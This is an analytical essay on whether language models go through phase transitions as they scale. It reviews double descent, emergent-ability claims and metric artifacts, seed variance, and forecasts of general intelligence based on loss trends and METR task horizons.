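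*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) interprets the threshold as a transition in the geometry of the solutions. Below the threshold, no parameter setting gives zero training error. Such settings first appear at the threshold, and above it they form a larger connected space. This is a qualitative change with parameter count, and physicists can calculate it exactly in simple models. The review notes that there is still no complete theory for deep networks.

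*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that researchers have also found this change in linear models and random forests, which combine many decision trees. The change alone therefore can't be evidence that a network has developed a new internal mechanism. The paper traces the pattern to work by the physicist Manfred Opper about three decades before it became well known in 2019.

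The threshold also doesn't stay at a fixed size. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) defines a training procedure's effective complexity as, roughly, the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly. The peak tends to appear when this number is close to the number of training examples. Training for longer can raise effective complexity without changing the network's size, so the same peak can appear as training continues. In experiments reported in *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), adding wrong labels to the training data made the peak higher and moved it to larger models. The paper also found that the peak does not always appear in deep learning.

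Language models usually operate far from this threshold. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 25 tokens per parameter. Text is also partly unpredictable, so a model can't reach zero training loss without memorising it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that double descent generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models. It also attributes this absence to common practices, such as stopping training early, that remove the peak.

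A developer could reach the threshold by training a very large model repeatedly on a small amount of text. *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (2025) compared next-token predictors with diffusion models, which learn to repair corrupted passages, using models with far more parameters than their data required. The diffusion models stayed below the threshold over a wider range of sizes, so the critical size depends on what the model learns to do, even when the data is the same.

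### The phase diagram of November 2026

Theories of toy models leave open whether trained language models have phases of their own. Song and colleagues used a phase diagram to follow the training of Pythia-1.4B. The diagram also includes other models, so it offers some evidence on this question.

Its two axes are *u*, how far a document stands apart from the others relative to the variation among its own tokens, and *d*_C, the effective number of directions in which those tokens vary. If *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are the amounts of variation along independent directions, then

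*d*_C = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + …)² / (*v*₁² + *v*₂² + …)

This equals *k* when the variation is spread equally over *k* directions. Plotting a document's two numbers at each layer gives a path across the diagram.

All eight trained models tested, from five families, settle in the same region, with a *u* of about 1 and a *d*_C of about 117. For comparison, the researchers made 156 untrained networks by replacing the weights inside the layers with random numbers. When those numbers were small, most paths drifted towards collapse, where the tokens of a document become nearly indistinguishable, and when they were large, most drifted towards noise, where documents can't be told apart. On average, the layers of trained models pull nearby paths together, while those of untrained networks push them apart along one direction.

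The order parameter is the share of late-layer hidden states that fall in the region occupied by trained models. The control parameter is the training step for a network in training and the scale of the random weights for an untrained one. Parameter count is neither the order parameter nor the control parameter. The experimenter measures both axes of the diagram from the hidden states rather than setting them.

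The trained models range from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, however, which provides some indirect evidence. Three of them are Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so one family spans the supposed threshold at 6.7 billion. All three end up in the region. Across the eight models, the typical distance from the group's average position corresponds to a factor of only about 1.2, compared with factors of 2 to 25 for groups of untrained networks. If crossing 6.7 billion parameters reorganised the overall geometry of hidden states, we could reasonably expect to see the change in this diagram.

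But the diagram would miss some of the changes that matter most here. Before calculating anything, Song and colleagues discarded the first 16 tokens of each document and any later token whose hidden state was more than eight times the median length. That removes attention sinks and massive activations. Both measures also subtract averages, so an outlier feature with the same value at every token would not show up. The diagram therefore can't confirm or refute the 2022 observation.

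The boundary between the two phases is a band in which trained and untrained states overlap. Song and colleagues suggest that the band is wide because real networks have few layers, and they expect it to narrow in deeper ones. A true phase transition would sharpen in this way as the system grows, with depth as the measure of its size. If they are right, larger networks would have a sharper boundary between trained and untrained states, but this is different from a boundary between small and large networks.

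## Jumps in test scores and their link to internal change

The belief that larger networks suddenly gain new abilities comes mainly from test scores. When a smaller model fails a task and a larger one does it well, the larger one seems to have gained a new ability. Whether this is true depends on how researchers score the answers, how much text they train each model on and how many copies of each model they train.

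### Abilities that appear above a certain size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of tasks on which small models score near chance and large ones do much better, a pattern they described as a phase transition. One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it below 13 billion parameters, as did Google's LaMDA models below 68 billion. For three-digit addition alone, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, quote accuracies of 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion.

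Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities gives a model size for 22 entries. These range from 40 million parameters, for eight-digit addition with written working, to 540 billion, for judging what a word means in context. Only three entries lie between 6 and 7.1 billion, so the abilities do not cluster around the size reported for outlier features. However, the listed sizes are rough because most developers had trained only a few models.

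Parameter count is also a poor predictor of when an ability appears. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models clearly beat guessing at 70 billion parameters in one series, 175 billion in another and 280 billion in a third, although all three took similar amounts of computing power to train. On 14 other tasks, Google's PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this, and they do not claim that any ability requires a specific size.

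### How a smooth error rate gives a steep score

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10.

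| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

As *p*, the chance of getting each token right, rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the score climbs from 11 to 60 per cent, while the number of wrong tokens keeps falling at the same rate. A small test makes the contrast look sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1 per cent has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, and a researcher would probably conclude that it lacks the ability.

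If the loss on each token falls as a power of model size, Schaeffer and colleagues' argument gives

accuracy = exp(−*K* · *N*^(−α))

where *K* is larger for longer answers. The addition scores above fit this formula fairly well. A curve through the first and last points has an α of about 0.90 and predicts 10 per cent at 13 billion parameters, close to the 8 per cent quoted. Three points cannot confirm a formula, but these three do not require a jump. An α of 0.90 is far higher than the values of 0.08 to 0.35 that researchers have found for overall loss, so addition would have to improve much faster with size than text prediction in general.

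Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy rose sharply with model size. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance (the number of tokens one would have to change, add or remove to correct an answer), the improvement was smooth. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

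They also examined BIG-Bench, the collection of more than 200 tasks from which Wei and colleagues took many of their examples. Over 92 per cent of the reported jumps appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, one for an exactly matching answer and one for ranking the right option first. That figure would mean less if most of the tasks used those scores. In a more direct test, they rescored LaMDA's published outputs on multiple-choice tasks, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

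Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. As the networks grew, the average error fell smoothly, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly. A magnitude cut-off can likewise make the share of layers that contain outliers rise abruptly.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that the "mirage" exists only because of the choice of metric, but the paper concludes only that some reported jumps are artifacts. It leaves open whether language models have other abilities that emerge suddenly.

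### What smoother scoring leaves unexplained

All-or-nothing scores measure something real, because most users need the whole answer to be right, and one wrong step in a long chain of reasoning can ruin the result. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

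Barak adds that people often can't divide a task into simpler parts until they have solved it, so they may have no smooth measure to extrapolate, even if they can predict the model's loss exactly. Researchers have since made some progress. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Snell and colleagues, who gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability to do it appear in less capable models than usual. From how this effect varied with the amount of extra training, they could predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

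Smoother scores can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows why the Brier score can improve without any gain in ability. On a question with four options, a model that gives a random option a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). A model that gives each option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75. The second model is better calibrated but no better at picking the right answer. Du and colleagues saw the Brier score improve in models that were still at chance, and it fell below 0.75 only when accuracy also began to rise. LaMDA's smooth improvement might partly reflect better calibration rather than greater ability.

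Token edit distance has a similar weakness. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on a word-unscrambling task, edit distance improved at first and then levelled off, although accuracy jumped at larger sizes. Edit distance also barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones and was only weakly related to whether the model got the answer exactly right.

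Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the jumps came from the way the tasks were scored. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even in models that scored near chance. But jumps also occurred in classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to produce a long series of correct tokens, and the loss did not help them predict when a jump would occur.

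Several jumps in test scores may share a cause. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Sheng Lu and colleagues, who attribute most supposedly emergent abilities to few-shot learning, along with memory and knowledge of language. If they are right, better use of examples in the prompt could raise scores on many tasks at once, and counting those tasks would overstate the number of separate changes inside the model.

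### A threshold in loss instead of size

Du and colleagues asked whether abilities depend on a model's size or on its loss. They trained more than 30 models of the same design, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved copies of three of these models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, about every 43 billion training tokens, up to a total of 2.5 or 3 trillion. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks.

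On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar set of exams in Chinese, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss.

The results at 6 billion parameters show that a size threshold may mean little. Models of this size and smaller stayed close to chance on the four benchmarks when trained on at most 500 billion tokens, but the 6-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens scored above chance. Similarly, Dettmers and colleagues found that the spread of outliers looked smoother when they plotted it against perplexity instead of size.

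A threshold in loss still produces a threshold in size if every model reads the same text. If the ability appears at a loss of η, the scaling law gives the smallest model that has it:

*N* = (*C* / (η − *L*∞))^(1/α)

With the invented values from the first section (*L*∞ = 1.7, *C* = 200 and α = 0.3), a loss threshold of 2.2 corresponds to about 470 million parameters and a threshold of 2.1 to about one billion. Lowering the loss threshold by 0.1 therefore roughly doubles the required size, so a modest change in training could greatly shift the apparent size threshold.

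The choice of score does not explain Du and colleagues' result. They found the same threshold on the two sets of exams when they measured the probability of the correct option, which is continuous. However, scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the curve bends rather than jumps. This looks more like a second-order transition than a first-order one, and nobody has shown that the bend gets sharper as any part of the system grows.

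The value of 2.2 is not universal, because loss depends on the training text and how it is divided into tokens. Du and colleagues checked the pattern on Meta's LLaMA series, using figures from the LLaMA paper. Most points again fell on one curve, but early in training the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues suggest that smoothing in the published graphs may have caused this. They also warn that further increases in size may not bring new thresholds.

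### Two groups of random seeds

Du and colleagues did not compare random seeds, so their experiments cannot show how much of a jump is due to chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, the networks formed two groups, one that mostly failed and one that did well.

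As the networks got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one network of each size would probably see a jump. In a similar experiment with a counting task, one seed gave a sharp jump with size while another gave an almost straight line. An earlier section described a gradual change in odds as a possibility, and these results show that it does occur, at least in small networks.

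The split into groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so it is not an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring. This counts against the view that a better metric will always turn a jump into a smooth curve.

The experiment also found a real threshold. No network did well on the longer numbers until it had three layers or, in the series that varied width, two attention heads per layer. At that point, a group of successful networks appeared abruptly. One-layer networks failed at every width tested, even though they perfectly added numbers of the lengths they had trained on. The threshold is a requirement on the network's shape, like the second layer that an induction head needs. It was well below the size at which most networks succeeded, so a study with one seed per size would have overestimated the minimum.

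Training many large language models from scratch would cost too much, so the researchers approximated this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the matrix that scores the next token, then trained each model further from 80 different resets. When 10 per cent of the training text came from MMLU, the smaller model's results split into two groups. Some copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. All copies of the larger model scored about 25 per cent or higher.

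The effect of size is uncertain here because the larger model went through the training text five times and the smaller one only twice. The amount of relevant text also mattered. When 5 per cent of the training text came from MMLU, most copies of the smaller model failed, but when more than 20 per cent did, all of them scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. Much of this jump therefore reflects whether the model had learned to answer in the right format, which is a much smaller change than gaining the knowledge MMLU is meant to test.

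In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Three-layer networks scored around 70 per cent on sentences that distinguish the rules, so they followed neither consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero. The deeper networks usually followed one rule consistently, and the random seed helped to determine which.

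In the language-model experiments, training loss across the 80 seeds had a smooth distribution with a single peak, rather than splitting into groups in this way. This complicates Du and colleagues' conclusion that models with the same loss have the same abilities. This conclusion may hold for typical models while individual models near a threshold differ widely in ability, which Du and colleagues could not have seen without comparing seeds.

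### Krakauer and colleagues' criterion

Two groups of scores suggest two kinds of network, but scores alone can't establish that. Krakauer and colleagues argue that researchers should speak of emergence in language models only when new internal representations accompany the new performance. They also require that these representations allow a simpler description of the network that still predicts what it does. Engineers, for example, can describe a flowing liquid by its pressure and total mass without tracking each molecule. The equivalent for a language model would be a small set of internal variables that explain how it performs a task without reference to individual weights.

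They list five conditions and require at least some of them to hold:

- **Scaling:** adding more components produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** a rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces such an organisation.
- **Compression:** the system forms compressed representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
- **Novel bases:** the system finds a small set of building blocks from which it can represent many cases.
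- **Generalisation:** what the system learns from one task helps it with others.

An abrupt rise in a test score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a phase shift in a network's internal structure. A computer program that lacks its final loop may fail every test and then pass them all once a programmer adds the loop, though its basic organisation has hardly changed. Training adjusts every weight in a language model to fit a body of text, so a model might similarly build up a skill piece by piece. Krakauer and colleagues therefore want evidence from inside the network.

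One possible example is a transformer that researchers trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, although nobody had given it one. But later work described this representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves. The example also involved no change in network size.

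The criterion helps to separate two claims that people often confuse, but it is hard to meet and doesn't test for abruptness. A useful representation that forms gradually as models grow could count as emergent, while a sudden spread of outlier features would count only if someone showed that it made the network's workings simpler to describe.

### Measuring scores and internals in the same models

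Few studies have measured performance and internal structure in the same models across a range of sizes. Those in the earlier section on circuits come closest. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy depended more on function-vector heads in larger models, with no clear break. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads at every size they examined in detail, and these models all gained about the same amount from earlier text. In both studies, the internal evidence is consistent with the behaviour, and neither jumps with size.

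The Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters may be an exception. Only the larger one could complete the sentence about John and Mary, and only it had the circuit for doing so. The ability and its mechanism therefore appeared between the same two sizes, but the change could be gradual, because there is no model between them.

Krakauer and colleagues cite unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on an image-recognition network. The pattern of variation in the network's weights changed from one mathematical form to another at the peak of double descent. This change is better evidence of a new mechanism than double descent alone, but it does not show that a similar change happens in language models.

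The cleanest recent study to measure both quantities varies training time. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers with about 142,000 parameters on sequences from an artificial process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, a network has to work out how likely each hidden state is. Farrugia-Roberts measured how accurately a linear formula could recover these probabilities from the last layer.

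Over 10 million training steps, the internal representation and the predictions both improved smoothly, each roughly following a power law. This correlation doesn't show that the better representation caused the better predictions. In a single run ten times as long, the representation later moved slightly away from the ideal probabilities and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts leaves the effect of parameter count to future work and calls the influence of scale on internal structure under-explored.

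Hong and Hong report the opposite pattern in a small model they trained on Shakespeare. Several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. They interpret this as a genuine reorganisation rather than a scoring artifact. The agreement between measures makes an artifact less likely, but word length and vocabulary describe the model's output and don't show what changed inside the model.

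Even if researchers measured both test scores and internal structure, the two might not change at the same time. Barez and colleagues review cases in which the internal change came first. Angelica Chen and colleagues found that attention heads began to follow grammatical relations during a sharp drop in loss, before the model improved on a grammar test. Suppressing this structure delayed the improvement. In other work, the circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat, and performance then rose quickly.

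A sharp change in behaviour can also come from gradual changes in many parts. In one controlled experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, many attention heads slowly became more like induction heads, and together they produced an abrupt improvement even though no single component changed suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* allows for a mixed case, in which a network gradually learns several features and then combines them into a new circuit, while a pass-or-fail test records only the final step.

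This evidence concerns training time more than size. In their review, Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. They consider it still an open question which of the remaining jumps reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

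## Does the evidence support general intelligence being a few jumps away?

Suppose someone argues that neural networks have already gone through several phase shifts and that general intelligence is only a few more away. The argument needs five claims:

1. The internals of neural networks change abruptly at certain sizes.
2. Those changes give the networks new abilities.
3. More such changes lie ahead, at sizes developers can afford to build.
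4. General intelligence needs only a few more of them.
5. Progress still comes mainly from making networks larger.

If all five are true, developers can expect to reach general intelligence by building somewhat larger networks. An advocate could start from the solid observations that induction heads form abruptly and help models use earlier text, and that GPT-3's accuracy at three-digit addition rose steeply with size. It is much harder to argue from these observations to the conclusion that somewhat larger networks will reach general intelligence.

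### Do abrupt changes produce new abilities?

Some structural thresholds are real, such as the second layer that induction heads need, but large language models have dozens of layers and are well past them. The evidence for abrupt change at larger sizes is much weaker. The spread of outlier features reported at 6.7 billion parameters depends heavily on how developers train the model, and other measurements show breaks at other sizes or none.

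The link between structure and ability is even weaker. Models that never form outlier features or massive activations perform about as well as ordinary ones, at least up to the sizes researchers have compared directly. Induction heads are a better example of a structure that brings an ability, but they form during training in both small and large models.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, also saw no very large jumps in ability from recent increases in training. Greenblatt had thought very fast progress was plausible in 2025, perhaps enough for models to complete software tasks that take a person eight hours. By August, developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but progress was only somewhat faster than before. This is moderate evidence against an abrupt gain in that range.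 It is not stronger because companies keep their parameter counts secret, and a bigger training run need not mean a bigger network.

### Why past shifts can't tell how many remain

If researchers had established three phase shifts beyond doubt, at 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, the tenfold spacing would suggest looking for another at 100 billion. Researchers still could not infer from the spacing whether that shift would be the last.

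Let *N* be the total number of shifts on the way to general intelligence. Networks meet the shifts in order as they grow, so if *N* is 3 or more, researchers will see the first three whatever *N* is. Bayes' rule then gives, for every *N* of at least 3,

*P*(*N* given the first three) = *P*(*N*) ÷ *P*(total of at least 3)

The observation rules out totals of one and two but doesn't change the relative odds of the others, so the estimate of how many shifts remain depends almost entirely on the starting assumption. If a forecaster began by treating every total from 1 to 10 as equally likely, the chance that one to three shifts remain is 3 in 8. If the forecaster began with every total from 1 to 100, it is 3 in 98.

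In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks. The captured tanks were roughly a random sample, so if their serial numbers were all low, the total was probably small. The same method can't estimate the total number of phase shifts in growing networks, because researchers always see the earliest ones first instead of a random sample.

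The calculation assumes that the sizes of the early shifts don't depend on how many come later. A good theory could connect the two, for instance by listing the mechanisms that general intelligence requires and showing that each appears in its own shift, but no such list exists. The quanta hypothesis, the nearest thing to a theory of discrete changes, predicts very many small ones, so counting the last few would make little sense.

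Measurements in real models do not show how large a network would have to be to reach another shift, or whether developers could build one that large. When the amount of training text grows in proportion to the network's size, a tenfold increase in parameters takes about a hundred times the computing power. A network ten times the size of today's largest might be affordable, but one a thousand times the size of today's largest would need about a million times the computing power.

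### What forecasters actually argue

*From GPT-4 to AGI* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) is the best-known forecast of another jump. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by any gain in the efficiency of the methods. If a developer uses ten times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises 30-fold.

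In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute rose by a factor of 30,000 to a million from GPT-2 to GPT-4, while the models went from roughly a preschooler's ability to a high-schooler's. He projected a further increase by a factor of a thousand to a million by 2027. He also expected more "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as tool use, better long-term memory and more computation per answer. He argued that these advances together could produce a model that works at the level of a human expert.

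In Aschenbrenner's forecast, a "jump" is a distance along a curve. GPT-3 came between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and OpenAI could have trained any number of other models in that range. The forecast would be the same if ability rose perfectly smoothly with effective compute, so it doesn't depend on a phase shift. It assumes that effective compute will keep growing and will keep adding about as much ability as before. Aschenbrenner names the supply of training data as a major uncertainty.

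Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, set out the scaling hypothesis in 2020, after the release of GPT-3. The hypothesis is that simple networks keep gaining more general abilities as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Branwen's follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), again relies on trends in performance, which it sums up as "the curves have not bent". It uses the term "phase transition" for automated theorem proving, but the evidence it gives is rapidly improving results on formal proofs, coding competitions and an olympiad problem.

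Branwen also suggests that reasoning might arrive late in training because correct reasoning rarely helps to predict the next token, whereas memorising facts lowers the loss a great deal. A network therefore has to learn an enormous number of facts before reasoning becomes worth learning. This resembles the quanta hypothesis, and it could make an ability seem to appear suddenly without any reorganisation of the whole network.

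In the follow-up, Branwen, one of the leading advocates of scaling, predicted that parameter counts would stop growing. Research on the Chinchilla models had shown that earlier networks were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Branwen therefore expected Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, to remain the largest dense transformer, and new abilities to emerge without a larger network once developers trained models of that size properly.

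Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, comes closest to predicting a phase shift. Ruthenis argues that general intelligence is all-or-nothing, meaning that a system either can build new abstractions and reason with them in long chains or can't. In this account, a system without this ability depends on rules of thumb that outside feedback must correct. Once it gains the ability, it can extend its own chains of ideas, and its internal organisation changes as this becomes its main way of thinking.

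Ruthenis's evidence is mostly about people. Human thought seems able to model anything, and nobody has yet found a subject it can't model in principle. Ruthenis gives no critical parameter count and thinks current transformers probably can't cross the threshold at all, since they can't reprogram themselves while they run.

A critic of this view accepts that such universality may be all-or-nothing, but expects the quantities behind it, such as how complex and general a system's rules of thumb are, to rise continuously, so that crossing the line brings no leap in ability. The critic also points out that a feedback loop already exists, because AI helps researchers build better AI, and sees no clear reason why a new loop should be much stronger. This seems right to me as far as the published evidence goes, since a yes-or-no property can appear at the end of a gradual process, just as a layer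 can pass a magnitude cut-off through steady growth.

Ruthenis doubts that tests of behaviour could settle the matter. An AI trained on everything known up to some date might reproduce the next few months of discoveries just by combining existing ideas. Reproducing the next 80 years of discoveries would be better proof, but most people couldn't do that either, even though they are generally intelligent. Ruthenis suggests removing one scientific field from the training text and seeing whether the AI can reinvent it from the problems that first motivated it.

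None of the three cases rests on outlier features or on any other reorganisation that researchers have measured. The weak structural evidence therefore doesn't affect Aschenbrenner's and Branwen's forecasts, which depend on the trends. It matters more for Ruthenis, whose claim is about what happens inside a system. Measurements of a system's internals could one day support that claim, but so far they don't.

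### Reasons to doubt a sudden arrival

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. By 2020 its researchers had examined nearly 40 trends and found ten events that clearly caused a sudden jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They had picked many of the trends because someone suspected a jump, so such jumps are probably less common in trends generally. In an earlier review, they found no convincing argument that AI would be an exception as it approached general intelligence.

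Nuclear weapons are among the ten, and they do have a size threshold, because a chain reaction sustains itself only above a critical mass of material. Physicists could estimate that mass in advance from the behaviour of neutrons, but nobody can do the equivalent calculation for general intelligence in a neural network.

Dettmers, whose team reported the shift at 6.7 billion parameters, rejects the conclusion. In a December 2025 blog post, he argued that physical limits rule out general intelligence, which he defines as including physical work. He wrote that steady gains in ability need exponentially growing resources, while the hardware that supplies them has little room left to improve. He expected scaling to continue for only one or perhaps two more years.

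Evidence from the first of those years counts against the forecast. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, more than it fell in the whole of the earlier period.

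Some of the contrast may come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the figures don't correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer produced 5 per cent fewer tokens from the same text, a loss of 0.90 per token would rise to about 0.95 with no change in the quality of prediction. That could hide roughly 40 per cent of the progress before 2026. The tokenizer change wouldn't explain the fall since February unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects an artifact, but Mowshowitz thinks one unlikely.

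A fall in loss doesn't show that larger networks caused it, since better data or training methods could explain much of the fall. Dettmers's argument is about hardware. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same results plotted against computing power, which OpenAI has not published. The forecast period also has a year left. Still, one would not expect an acceleration from a method close to exhaustion.

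### Task horizons from 2025 to late 2026

METR's time horizon measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined it as the time that people typically need for tasks the model completes half the time. The usual estimate assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly with task length:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 27 hours and an invented β of 0.6, a model succeeds at half of 27-hour tasks and 80 per cent of 2.7-hour tasks.

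The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached as much as 27 hours by November 2026, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Going from 1 hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months on average. This is slower than the reported 3.6 months, so growth has probably sped up, although METR also introduced harder tasks along the way.

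This growth is very fast, but it looks like a steady exponential. One apparent leap came in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. A 3.6-month doubling time would predict about 8 hours. But the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data are consistent with either a leap or the trend.

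The scale used to measure ability can also make a small gain look like a jump. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A small gain in ability could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but a much larger gain is needed to raise it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time people take. The growth since March 2025 started from a horizon of about an hour, above that range, so this effect probably doesn't inflate it.

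Time horizons measured on test tasks may overstate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at an 80 per cent success rate and found that estimates derived from METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Models are also weak at judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. These gaps matter for how close general intelligence is, because much human work has no answer that a program can check.

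### How much of the progress came from size

OpenAI's record is evidence against the claim that progress still comes mainly from larger networks. Mowshowitz notes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, the company's base models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The gains of that period came almost entirely from post-training (the stages after pretraining) and from the move to reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

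Kaplan's figures from December 2026 make the point with numbers. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary on his article, quotes these losses and scores on Anthropic's own index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

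*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also gives these scores for GPT-4o and o3, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with no real change in loss. The larger GPT-4.5 scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and some of that gain may have come from better post-training. The comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning, because o1 and o3 had both.

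The timing of the wider speed-up points the same way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged. The match is loose, since OpenAI didn't release o1 until that September. A related Epoch AI analysis found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. A general reorganisation of larger networks would not obviously favour those two subjects.

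In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) examined 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and its base model's loss in predicting text. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. About 52 per cent of the progress (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent) therefore came without any improvement in text prediction.

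Size accounts for at most the other half, because better data and training methods also lower the loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models. His estimate is also an average over January 2025 to July 2026, so it could fail to reflect a recent change. OpenAI's base models have improved quickly since early 2026, and the reason is not public.

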